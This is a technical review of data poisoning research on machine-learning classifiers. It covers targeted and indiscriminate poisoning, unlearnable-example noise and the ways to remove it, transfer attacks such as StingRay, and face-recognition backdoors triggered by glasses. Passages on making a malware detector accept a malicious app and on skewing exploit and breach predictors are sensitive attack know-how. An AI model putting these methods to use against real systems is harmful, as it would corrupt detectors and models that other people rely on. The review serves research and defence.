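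Han and colleagues still used gradient matching as one of their three representative clean-label attacks in October 2026. Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients through a whole training run and used them to lower overall accuracy, a goal they describe as strictly harder than attacking specific test inputs. Such gradients would seem to suit targeted attacks too.

The most thorough recent test of gradient matching from scratch is by Xu and colleagues. Their attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training scheme, and poisons 1 percent of CIFAR-10. They first attacked 100 airplane photographs, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every photograph and testing each attack on eight ResNet-18 victims. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but few attacks had a success rate near that average. About 59 percent of the attacks worked on all eight victims, while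 17 percent worked on fewer than 40 percent of the victims.

They then ran 72,000 attacks on the easiest and hardest images of every class, ranked by how often clean networks classified them correctly during training. For airplanes, the attacks succeeded 93.83 percent of the time on the easy images and 47.28 percent on the hard ones. Some of the easy successes did not depend on the attack, because in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean network already assigned the image to that class. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from a later analysis for that reason.

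The trained network's confidence poorly predicts which images the attack can flip. In one comparison, images that networks had sometimes misclassified during training ended with an average confidence of 99.99 percent in the correct class, yet the attack flipped them 90.5 percent of the time. Images that networks had classified correctly almost throughout training ended with slightly lower confidence, but were flipped only 46.8 percent of the time.

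The gap in attack success between hard and easy images widens at smaller budgets. For dogs, a budget of 1 percent gave a success rate above 96 percent on both hard and easy images. At 0.1 percent, or 50 poisons, the rate was 26.3 percent for the hard images and 66.2 percent for the easy ones. The gap also depends on the victim's architecture. On VGG-13, a budget of 1 percent flipped the easiest images every time, but the hardest only 9 or 22 percent of the time, depending on the class the attacker wanted.

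## How can small changes to a whole dataset ruin test accuracy?

An attacker who alters 1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images can often change the network's prediction for one chosen image. This does little to overall test accuracy, because the network still learns from the other 99 percent what most dogs and ships look like. Accuracy falls much further when the attacker changes nearly every training image by an amount too small to notice. In some experiments it drops almost to 10 percent, the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10.

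### Poisoning a few percent of the images

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested an attack that adds poisoned images equal in number to 3 percent of the training set. The attacker knows the training data, the victim's architecture and the training procedure, and trains a separate network to turn ordinary training images into poisons without changing their labels. After every 20 steps of training a simulated victim, the attacker computes the implicit gradient of the victim's loss on validation images and adjusts the poison-making network to raise that loss.

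On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95 to 89.41 percent and took 162 hours on eight GPUs. With the same budget, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.16 percentage points and an adapted version of MetaPoison lowered it by 2.05. Earlier attacks had looked stronger partly because researchers tested them on small training sets. Back-gradient optimisation, for example, did well against a linear classifier trained on 1,000 digits, but on the full MNIST dataset it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points after 2,153 hours of computation.

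These results could mean that the attackers searched badly, or that a few poisons cannot move a network far. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, separated the two explanations by working backwards. Their attacker first picks a harmful set of parameters θ′, usually by corrupting a trained model's parameters directly, and then looks for poisons that would make training settle there. Training settles where the total gradient is zero, so the poisons' gradients have to cancel those of the clean data:

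$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta')+r\,g_{\text{poison}}(\theta')=0$$

Each *g* is an average gradient, and *r* is the number of poisons per clean example. The attack, called gradient cancelling, adjusts the poisons' pixels to bring the left side as close to zero as possible.

For logistic regression, this equation sets a minimum number of poisons. Suppose the inner product of θ′ and the clean gradient is 0.5, so that training on the clean data would shrink the harmful parameters. A poison with score *t* in favour of its own label pushes the other way with strength *t*/(1 + *e*ᵗ), which never exceeds about 0.28. The push is weak when the score is low, and also when it is high, because the model already fits the poison. The attacker therefore needs at least 0.5/0.28, or about 1.8, poisons for every clean example, however well designed they are. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because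 its loss lets a single extreme poison push as hard as the attacker likes.

At small budgets, gradient cancelling reduced accuracy much more than earlier attacks did. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10, starting from 94.95 percent.

| Poisons added, relative to the clean training set | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
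| The 2022 attack with a poison-making network | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient matching, adapted to lower overall accuracy | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |

So the earlier searches were indeed poor. But even with as many poisons as clean images, the network kept about 77 percent accuracy. The harmful parameters the attacker aimed for would have lowered accuracy by only 21.69 points, so this experiment does not show what aiming for more harmful parameters would do. The poisons may also be unrealistic images. On MNIST, with a budget of 3 percent, Lu and colleagues found that a convolutional network lost 9.55 points of accuracy, but only 5.87 when the poisons were restricted to the clean data's range of values. The exact-gradient attack by Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy by about as much on CIFAR-10, but their attacker could also change labels.

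Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced neural networks to random guessing on CIFAR-10 with as little as 1 percent poisoned data. Their attacker sees the victim's current weights at every training step and adds new poisons to every batch. At each step, the attacker computes a gradient that would undo the victim's progress, then searches for images and labels that produce nearly the same gradient. A participant in a jointly trained model might have this access, but someone who plants images once does not. Bouaziz and colleagues suspected that ordinary poisoning attacks do so little to overall accuracy because they lack this repeated access, more than because poisoned data is inherently weak.

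### Changing every image a little

An outsider who wanted to change a whole training set would have to break into the database that holds it, which Lu and colleagues consider less realistic than adding images. The data's owner can change it easily. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) give the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a working model from it. People who post photographs online may also want to stop companies that scrape them from doing this. Researchers call images altered for this purpose "unlearnable examples". Papers on the subject often call the owner the defender and the scraper the attacker, but the owner is solving the same problem as someone who mounts an availability attack, and has to alter the images before anyone collects them.

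An invisible change to each pixel can matter so much because its effects add up across the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the owner picks a random pattern of pluses and minuses for each class, and raises or lowers each value in that class's images by 8 steps out of 255 to match. If a linear classifier adds up the pixel values using the same signs, the pattern contributes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 to the sum. If pixel values vary between images by about 60 steps, ordinary image content changes the sum by only about 60 × √3,072, or roughly 3,300. The pattern's effect is therefore more than seven times as large as the ordinary variation, and the classifier can sort the training images without using their content.

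### Training a network to make the noise

Feng and colleagues do not choose the pattern by hand. They train a generator, a network *g* that takes an image and returns noise to add to it, with a last layer that keeps the noise within the perturbation size. With ξ for the generator's parameters, the problem is:

$$\max_{\xi}\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta(\xi)),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\xi)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+g_\xi(x_i);\theta),y_i\big)$$

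The classifier trains on noisy images, and the generator's aim is to make that classifier do badly on the same images without noise, which stand in for future test images. Updating the two networks in turn did not converge, so Feng and colleagues repeated the following loop 500 times:

1. Train a surrogate classifier from random weights on the noisy images, with the generator fixed, and record the weights at every step.
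2. Return to each recorded set of weights, simulate one training step on noisy images, and measure the updated classifier's loss on clean images.
3. Change the generator to raise that loss.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of about 8, the noise lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy from 77.28 to 28.77 percent. In a two-class task with photos of bulbuls and jellyfish, at a size of 25.5, accuracy fell from 88.5 to 54.2 percent, close to the 50 percent that guessing gives. On MNIST, at a size of 76.5, it fell from 99.32 to 0.25 percent. Guessing would get 10 percent of digits right, so the classifier had learned to mislabel clean digits consistently. The noise also lowered the accuracy of other network designs and, on MNIST, of random forests and support vector machines. The owner needs the full training set and a surrogate model, but doesn't need to know the victim's architecture.

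### Lowering the loss, or raising it

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) uses noise that makes training easier. If the noise has already brought the loss on an image near zero, the gradient is near zero too, and the network has almost nothing left to learn from that image. The owner therefore looks for noise that minimises the same loss the network minimises:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

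In practice, the owner alternates between training a surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the noise δ. Each image can have its own noise, or all images in a class can share one pattern. The paper reports that networks trained on these images do no better than guessing on clean ones. The effect was nearly as large in later tests. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), error-minimising noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.40 to 18.47 percent.

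Fowl and colleagues did the opposite in 2021. As Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe the method, the owner trains one classifier on clean data, fixes its weights θ_c, and changes each image to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta_c),y_i\big)$$

An attacker can alter training images the way an evasion attacker alters test images, but keep their correct labels. If the changes make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, a network that trains on the picture learns to connect cat-like details with the label "dog". The search for these changes has to be thorough. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that noise from 20 search steps fails to mislead networks during training, while noise from 250 steps succeeds.

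The method is fast, but researchers disagree about its strength. One comparison cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong ranked it above the neural tangent attack described below, and another ranked it lower. In their own test with a pretrained ResNet-50, it did the least damage of eight methods, leaving the network with 76.56 percent accuracy.

### Replacing the surrogate with a formula

The owner in all three methods has to guess a network. Yuan and Wu (2021) avoided this by using a mathematical result about very wide networks. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another:

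$$K(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta)\big]$$

In the one-parameter model *y* = θ*x*, the gradient with respect to θ is *x*, so the kernel between the inputs 2 and 3 is 6. If the model's output at 2 is 1 too low, a training step of size 0.1 raises its output at 3 by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

As a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training, and the average output of the trained network has an explicit formula. With squared error and step size η, the output on validation images *V* after training for time *t* on perturbed images *P* with labels *Y* is:

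$$\bar f_t(V)=K_{VP}\,K_{PP}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{PP}t}\big)\,Y$$

If the one-parameter model trains on the single point (2, 2), the formula's output at 3 approaches (6/4) × 2 = 3, which is correct for θ = 1. The formula lets the owner differentiate the validation loss with respect to the noise without simulating any training. The owner needs the training images and labels, a validation set and a choice of *t*, but no knowledge of the victim's network.

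In the test by Wang, Ni and colleagues, neural tangent noise lowered test accuracy from 93.40 to 11.83 percent. Results vary widely between studies, and accuracy was 40.78 percent in another experiment with a ResNet-18, cited by Hapuarachchi and Xiong. In one comparison, neural tangent noise took 5.2 hours to generate, while error-maximising noise took half an hour.

### Noise that needs no network

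Making autoregressive noise requires no data or trained model. For each class, the owner chooses a rule that computes each noise value from the values before it. Suppose the rule for ships is that each value is the average of the previous two. Starting from 4 and 0, the noise continues 2, 1, 1.5; starting from 0 and 8, it continues 4, 6, 5. A filter that subtracts the average of the previous two values from the current one outputs zero on both sequences. Convolutional networks consist largely of such small filters, so they can easily learn to recognise the rule. Because the noise does not depend on the images, an owner can use it on any dataset. In an experiment by Wang, Ni and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 93.40 to 13.91 percent.

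Liu and colleagues use only a linear classifier *h*. They train it on the clean images, then find noise δ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(h(\delta_i),y_i\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D\big(h(x_i-\delta_i),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

and publish *x* − δ. The first term makes the noise alone enough for the classifier to tell the class. The second term, where *D* measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, makes the classifier rate all classes equally likely when it looks at the altered image. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which gives most of the weight to the first term.

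The computation for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. A ResNet-18's accuracy still fell from 92.11 to 12.77 percent, and four other architectures ended between 14 and 20.3 percent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where random guessing would be 1 percent accurate, the ResNet-18 fell from 66 to 2.26 percent.

### Is the noise a shortcut?

These methods optimise different things but have much the same effect. The usual explanation, from Yu and colleagues in 2022, is that the noise is a shortcut, a cue to the class that a network can learn more easily than the content of the image. The network reaches a low training loss by using the cue, so training does little to teach it what a ship looks like. Clean test images lack the cue, so the network fails on them.

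Feng and colleagues found early evidence for this when they gave their trained classifiers only the noise. The classifiers predicted the images' true labels 95, 93 and 73 percent of the time on the three datasets. Yu and colleagues fitted simple linear models to the noise from four attacks and got over 90 percent training accuracy each time. They then made noise directly from simple patterns that a linear model can separate, without optimising its effect on a network, and it did more harm than most of the optimised attacks. The success of noise built with a linear classifier is further evidence. Liu and colleagues also found that networks trained on several kinds of unlearnable examples behaved more like linear models than networks trained on clean data.

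A scraper has only the altered images, not the noise by itself, so Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to those images. Its training accuracy was 48.04 percent on clean CIFAR-10, more than 99.7 percent on images with error-minimising or neural tangent noise, and 76.12 percent on images with error-maximising noise. A scraper can therefore detect several kinds of noise by checking whether a very simple model fits the training images suspiciously well.

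A cue that a linear model can read is sufficient for the attack but not necessary. The main counterexample is autoregressive noise, which ruins the test accuracy of networks trained from scratch. Logistic regression fitted only 48.75 percent of the images containing this noise, hardly more than for clean images. The noise still gives the network a shortcut, because a rule that a small filter can detect is easier to learn than what a ship looks like.

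When networks train on unlearnable examples, test accuracy often reaches a high peak early and then falls, according to findings cited in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025). In the paper's own experiment with a small linear model, training first moved towards the parameters that suit clean data and then drifted away. This order is hard to explain if the noise is simply the easiest thing to learn, since one would expect the network to learn it first. Ye, Su and Qian suggest that the noise leaves most of the network's weights in flat regions, where changing them barely affects the training loss. But noise made from adversarial examples reduced accuracy without producing this flatness. The flatness could also be a result of the shortcut, since there is little loss left to reduce once the noise has made the training images easy.

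Ye and colleagues also found that the protection is much narrower than the word "unlearnable" implies. They trained networks on perturbed images to do several tasks at once, including scene classification, depth estimation and segmentation (dividing an image into regions). The noise did little harm, and networks could still learn to segment the images well. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a cue to an image's class doesn't help a network find the edges of objects. This limitation is serious for owners, who cannot know what a scraper will train a model to do.

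### When only part of the data is perturbed

Test accuracy collapses only if the attacker changes nearly all the images. Liu and colleagues describe unlearnable examples as fundamentally unable to greatly reduce test accuracy when only part of the dataset contains the noise. The clean images have no shortcut, so the network has to learn their content to fit them, and what it learns also works on test images.

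Researchers therefore test whether the perturbed images contribute anything to training. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) follows the usual procedure of training one model on the clean and perturbed images together and another on the clean images alone. If the two models are about equally accurate, the perturbed images added nothing useful. An owner whose photographs make up a tenth of a scraped dataset can hope to make those photographs useless for training, but not to ruin the model's accuracy.

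But when the perturbed images made up whole classes in the same paper's tests, accuracy on those classes fell to nearly 0 percent, while the other classes were largely unaffected. This could matter in face recognition, where each person is a class and someone might be able to perturb every picture of themselves, unless they appear in other people's photographs.

### Removing the noise, and making it harder to remove

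A scraper who suspects noise can use adversarial training, which changes each image within a small radius to raise the loss as much as possible and trains the network on the changed images. The network cannot rely on a cue that such small changes can hide. Hapuarachchi and Xiong adversarially trained a VGG-19 on eight protected versions of CIFAR-10, with a radius of 4 steps per pixel. Adversarial training on clean data typically gives about 85 percent accuracy. The table also gives their results for ordinary training of a pretrained ResNet-50.

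| Noise | Adversarially trained VGG-19 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | 85.11% | 76.56% |
| Trained generator (Feng and colleagues) | 84.91% | 40.21% |
| Neural tangent | 83.41% | 55.32% |
| Autoregressive | 79.94% | 57.95% |
| Error-minimising | 72.41% | 30.76% |
| Robust error-minimising | 51.09% | 52.88% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 12.20% | 32.21% |

Adversarial training removed nearly all the protection that the first three kinds of noise provided, but it takes much more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data.

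*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) traces the failure of error-minimising noise to the trainer's changes, which can raise the loss again after the noise has lowered it. The paper's remedy is to put those changes into the owner's problem, so that the noise δ minimises the loss after the worst change *a*:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\|a_i\|\le\rho}\;\sum_i\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i+a_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

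The robust error-minimising noise in the table takes over 15 hours of GPU time to compute for CIFAR-10. The one-pixel shortcut also resists adversarial training, but its method is simpler. It changes one pixel in each image, and the change depends on the image's class. It resists adversarial training because the change to that pixel is large enough to fall outside the radius that the trainer considers.

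Scrapers also have methods that need much less computation. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with error-minimising noise, and it reached 24.82 percent accuracy with ordinary cropping and flipping. When they also converted the images to greyscale, it reached 89.15 percent, which matched training on clean greyscale images. Greyscale brought accuracy to 69.35 percent even on images with the robust version of this noise. JPEG compression also weakens many kinds of noise. If a linear model can detect the noise, a scraper can use one to find the cue and subtract it. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on images with neural tangent noise from 40.78 to 82.21 percent.

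Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, automate the choice of countermeasure. They train a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut. They then search combinations of up to 18 ordinary image operations, such as blurring and shearing, for those that raise the surrogate's loss most while keeping the picture recognisable. An operation that raises the loss has probably damaged the shortcut.

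Ordinary training with these operations left accuracy near 25 percent. Dang and colleagues had to begin with a phase in which the network trains only on the version of each image that is hardest for it. A ResNet-18 then reached 80 percent accuracy when trained on images with error-minimising noise and 85.88 percent with neural tangent noise. Choosing operations at random gave 77.29 and 80.28 percent, so most of the recovery came from varied operations and the hard-example phase. Random choice did better than the searched operations on autoregressive noise, which was not used in the search.

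Owners have responded by combining different kinds of noise. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds fine pixel noise and shifts the brightness of the red, green and blue channels by an amount that depends on the class. The colour shift survives JPEG compression, which mostly removes fine detail. Cleaning an image with a diffusion model removes fine noise well but is less suited to removing a smooth change in colour. Under seven countermeasures, networks trained on these images had lower average accuracy than networks trained on 12 earlier kinds of unlearnable data.

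### The problem of pretrained networks

Most of this research assumed that the scraper trains from scratch, but many people start from a pretrained network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet, using protected versions of CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 reached 84.10 percent test accuracy when fine-tuned on clean images, 61.82 percent with error-minimising noise, and 74.46 percent with the robust version of that noise. When they replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time, accuracy fell steadily. A pretrained network already has features that describe the content of images, so the noise is no longer much easier to use than the content.

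Freezing the early layers weakens the noise further. Wang, Ni and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on images with autoregressive noise and measured 79.27 percent test accuracy when they froze the first two of its four blocks, compared with 12.41 percent when they froze the last two. They argue that early layers trained on natural images filter out patterns unlike anything in such images. Frozen layers help a feature collision attack because the attacker fits the poison to that particular network, whereas these kinds of noise rely on the victim's model learning a new cue.

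Li and colleagues therefore designed a separate noise for each class to override the features a pretrained network has already learned. The owner simulates fine-tuning a pretrained network on images with their own class's noise, then adjusts the noise so that the network classifies a dog image with the cat noise as a cat. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached only 14.40 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and three other pretrained architectures reached between 14.8 and 22.1 percent.

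The owner still needs a pretrained network to compute such noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that noise fitted to one set of ImageNet weights protected images against those weights but often failed against others. Their method constrains the noise so that the early layers respond to it as they would to natural image content and pass it on to the deeper layers. In their tests on three datasets, this noise remained more effective than that of earlier methods when the scraper froze early layers or used different pretrained weights.

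## What can an attacker do without knowing the victim model?

An attacker needs a network to collide features, match gradients or train a noise generator. A weak-knowledge attacker lacks some or all of the victim's weights, architecture, training data and outputs, and so has to use a substitute network or an attack that doesn't need one.

### Training a stand-in

The usual approach is a transfer attack. The attacker trains one or more surrogate models on data like the victim's, computes poisons against them with a white-box method, and leaves the poisons where the victim's owner will collect them. The attacker never queries or sees the victim model, so they cannot correct a bad guess about it. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) consider attackers without query access the most realistic kind.

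An attacker may need a substitute for only part of the victim's system. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned linear regression models. Their attacker lacks the training data but can approximate the victim's parameters by training on another dataset with the same distribution. They call this a grey-box attack and say an earlier paper mislabelled the same setting as black-box. Their own description is also unclear, because they first write that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and a paragraph later that the attacker has no information about the model's structure.

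### Why poisons transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with three quantities. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the victim's loss on clean validation data and can move one poison *x* a short straight-line distance ε. Let *L* be that loss after the victim has trained on the poison, and *L̂* the same loss for the surrogate. The attacker can compute only the surrogate's gradient, so the best available move is in that direction:

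$$\hat\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat L}{\|\nabla_x\hat L\|}$$

For a small move, the victim's loss rises by about

$$\hat\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L=\epsilon\cdot\underbrace{\|\nabla_x L\|}_{S}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\nabla_x\hat L^{\top}\,\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x\hat L\|\,\|\nabla_x L\|}}_{R}$$

*S* is the size of the victim's input gradient, which measures how sharply the victim's loss responds to changes in the poison. *R* is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. For example, suppose the victim's gradient is (12, 5), with length 13, and the surrogate's is (3, 4). A white-box attacker who moves the poison by 0.1 raises the victim's loss by 1.3. An attacker who follows the surrogate moves it by (0.06, 0.08) and raises the loss by 1.12, or 86 percent as much, because *R* is 0.86. The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference.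 (These are gradients with respect to the poison's inputs. The gradients in gradient matching are with respect to the network's weights.)

The attacker cannot influence *S*, because *S* depends only on the victim. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, tends to make *S* smaller. In a support vector machine, for instance, the gradient is proportional to the weight that training gives the poison, and that weight is larger when regularisation is weak.

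The third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss. If an attacker trained the surrogate again on a fresh sample of similar data, the loss at the same point would change somewhat, and *V* is the variance of that loss:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2$$

The average is over surrogate training sets 𝒟. If three surrogates have losses of 1, 1 and 4 at a point, the mean of the squared losses is 6 and the square of the mean loss is 4, so *V* is 6 − 4 = 2. When *V* is large, the attacker's search may find a poison that does well only because of quirks in one surrogate's data.

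Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that distinguish the digits 8 and 9, adding up to 125 poisons to 500 training images, or 20 percent of the resulting set. They made the poisons on support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularisation, and tried them on the same kinds of model and on random forests and neural networks. With full knowledge of the victim, the weakly regularised version of each algorithm was easier to poison, as the theory predicts for *S*. Alignment correlated with the ratio of the error caused by surrogate-based poisons to the error caused by white-box poisons. In some cases this ratio was above one, meaning that the surrogate-based poisons did more damage. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can help the search find better poisons.

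*V* mattered less. Strongly regularised surrogates with a low *V* worked best for evasion attacks. For poisoning, the best surrogates were generally regularised about as strongly as the victim, and a higher *V* helped among support vector machines. A repeat with photographs of faces confirmed most of this but found no significant difference between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates, perhaps because each training set had only 300 images.

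An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can't compute *R*, because that requires the victim's gradient. Demontis and colleagues recommend finding out how strongly the victim is regularised and training a similar surrogate, but this also requires knowledge about the victim. The evidence also comes from small two-class problems in which the attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy. Random forests resisted the poisons well, and so did neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Both kinds of model may have enough capacity to fit a few odd examples without changing their other predictions.

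### How StingRay works

Suciu and colleagues built StingRay to flip one chosen prediction and to work on very different kinds of classifier. The attacker trains a surrogate on whatever data is available and then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random base input that already has the class the attacker wants and lies within a set distance of the target.
2. Change a few of its attributes to match the target's.
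3. Discard the result if it would do too much harm on its own, since a defence that checks examples individually might catch it.
4. Otherwise add it to the poisons and retrain the surrogate.
5. Repeat until the surrogate gives the target the wanted class or the poison budget runs out.
6. Call off the attack if the target has not flipped or the surrogate's general performance has dropped too far.

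Each poison shares only a few attributes with the target, so it still looks like an ordinary member of its class. The shared attributes differ from poison to poison, and training on all of them leads the classifier to associate the target's attributes with the wrong class.

The first of Suciu and colleagues' four applications was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker changes the poison image's pixels so that its values in one hidden layer move towards the target's, much as in a feature collision. Using an earlier layer makes the attack transfer better but requires larger changes to the image.

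In the second, the attacker wants an Android malware detector to accept a malicious app, and adds about ten of that app's attributes, such as permissions, to harmless apps. The attacker does not control how the modified apps are labeled, so Suciu and colleagues built thousands of them and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. When VirusTotal still considered the original app benign, it also considered the modified version benign 89 percent of the time.

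The third is the exploit predictor that learns from tweets and vulnerability databases. An attacker with a new exploit tweets about similar, unexploited vulnerabilities, using the words that people use about the vulnerability it targets. The fourth predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. An attacker who plans to hack one organisation gets other organisations blacklisted for malicious activity, so that the classifier learns to give blacklisting less weight.

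The table gives the results when the attacker knows everything about the victim.

| Application | Victim model | Average number of poisons | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Convolutional network | 16 | 70% |
| Android malware | Linear support vector machine | 77 | 50% |
| Exploit prediction | Linear support vector machine | 7 | 6% |
| Breach prediction | Random forest | 18 | 34% |

In exploit prediction, knowledge is not enough when the attacker has little control. The attacker cannot edit the vulnerability databases, and if they contain few entries like the target, the budget of 20 poisons runs out before the prediction changes. Control also mattered in breach prediction, where the attack succeeded 63 percent of the time in one of two scenarios but only 5 percent in the other, in which the attacker could influence fewer attributes.

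### Taking knowledge away one piece at a time

Suciu and colleagues then weakened the attacker along each dimension of FAIL, their scheme for describing what an attacker knows, can read and can change. They measured three success rates, all reported as percentages. Perceived success is how often the surrogate gives the target the wanted class, which is all the attacker can observe. Actual success is how often the victim does so when the attacker launches only the attacks that worked on the surrogate. Potential success is how often the victim would do so if the attacker launched every attack. The image tests used 100 targets and the malware tests used 1,717.

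| Victim | What limits the attacker | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| Images | Cannot see 39% of the pixels | 87 | 63 | 67 |
| Images | Cannot see 66% of the pixels | 84 | 71 | 74 |
| Images | Surrogate has fewer layers | 83 | 65 | 68 |
| Images | Has 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 73 | 68 | 76 |
| Images | Can change only half the pixels | 80 | 71 | 76 |
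| Malware | Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Malware | Knows 60% of the attributes | 77 | 12 | 13 |
| Malware | Knows 20% of the attributes | 79 | 3 | 5 |
| Malware | Surrogate uses another training algorithm | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| Malware | Has a tenth of the training data | 69 | 27 | 27 |
| Malware | Can change only attributes from the manifest file | 32 | 32 | 32 |

On images, not knowing the victim model made little difference. The actual success rate stayed between 63 and 71 percent in every row, and much of that variation could be chance, since a rate near 70 percent on 100 targets has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Even the attacker with full knowledge mispredicted the outcome of some attacks, because the training software processed examples in a varying order. But in these tests the attacker could fill an eighth or more of a training batch with poisons, and that control may have made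 up for missing knowledge.

The malware detector was much more sensitive. An attacker who knew a fifth of its attributes thought 79 percent of the attacks had worked, but only 3 percent had. Poisons that copy the target's known attributes cannot train the detector to ignore the ones the attacker doesn't know, which still count against the target. The surrogate lacks those attributes, so it is easier to fool than the victim, and the attacker is more confident than one with full knowledge.

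An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can also be too cautious. When Suciu and colleagues gave the surrogate stronger regularisation than the malware detector, perceived success was 38 percent and actual success 35 percent, but potential success was 48 percent, almost as high as with full knowledge. The surrogate was harder to poison than the victim, so the attacker called off attacks that would have worked. This fits the advice from Demontis and colleagues to match the surrogate's regularisation to the victim's.

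More data did not always help the attacker either. In two image tests, the attacker's training set included images that the victim did not have. Actual success was 69 percent when the attacker had 45,000 images and 62 percent with 50,000. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a poison works partly because its unaltered base is also in the victim's training data, and that an attacker with more images the victim lacks is more likely to choose one of them as the base. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

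Evasion lost far more of its success than StingRay did when the attacker lacked the same kinds of knowledge. Suciu and colleagues tested a well-known evasion attack on a network that classifies handwritten digits. It succeeded 80 percent of the time with full knowledge, 10 percent when the surrogate had one layer fewer, and 3 percent when the attacker could not see the outermost three pixels on each side. StingRay was tested on a different dataset, so the comparison is only rough.

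### No knowledge, but a choice of labels

Chen and colleagues assumed a backdoor attacker who did not know the model or its data and had no surrogate model. The attacker controlled only the poisons' labels and the test input. The victim was a face recognition network trained from scratch on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the test input as the chosen person with a probability above 85 percent.

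In one version, a single photograph triggers the backdoor. The attacker makes five copies with random noise that changes each pixel value by at most 5, and labels them with someone else's name. Chen and colleagues ran this ten times with different photographs and names. Every time, the network gave the chosen name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 97.50 and 97.85 percent, compared with 97.83 percent without poisoning. This attack is close to simply adding the target input with a wrong label, but it also covers small variations between photographs.

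In the other version, the key is a pattern that works on many faces, such as a pair of glasses. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisons gave a success rate above 90 percent. This worked even when the attacker blended the glasses into the training images at 20 percent opacity, so that people would hardly notice them, and used them at full strength only at test time. But success depended heavily on the pattern. With large black-framed reading glasses blended in the same way, 57 poisons gave a success rate of 7.25 percent. Chen and colleagues needed up to 577 poisons to exceed 90 percent with every pair they tried.

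The 57 poisons are about one in 10,000 of the training images, but they all have the same label. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so the poisons would make up roughly a tenth of the images with that label. This helps explain why the network learns the pattern so readily.

The attacker also had some help from the data. The attacker had none of the training images, but Chen and colleagues took the photographs for the poisons from a separate part of the same face dataset, which had been prepared in the same way. They partly addressed this by photographing five friends in real glasses. Five poisons made from any one of the 50 photographs still worked every time. With real sunglasses as the pattern, 40 poisons were enough for complete success with two of the friends, but the attack did not reach 100 percent with the others even with 200.

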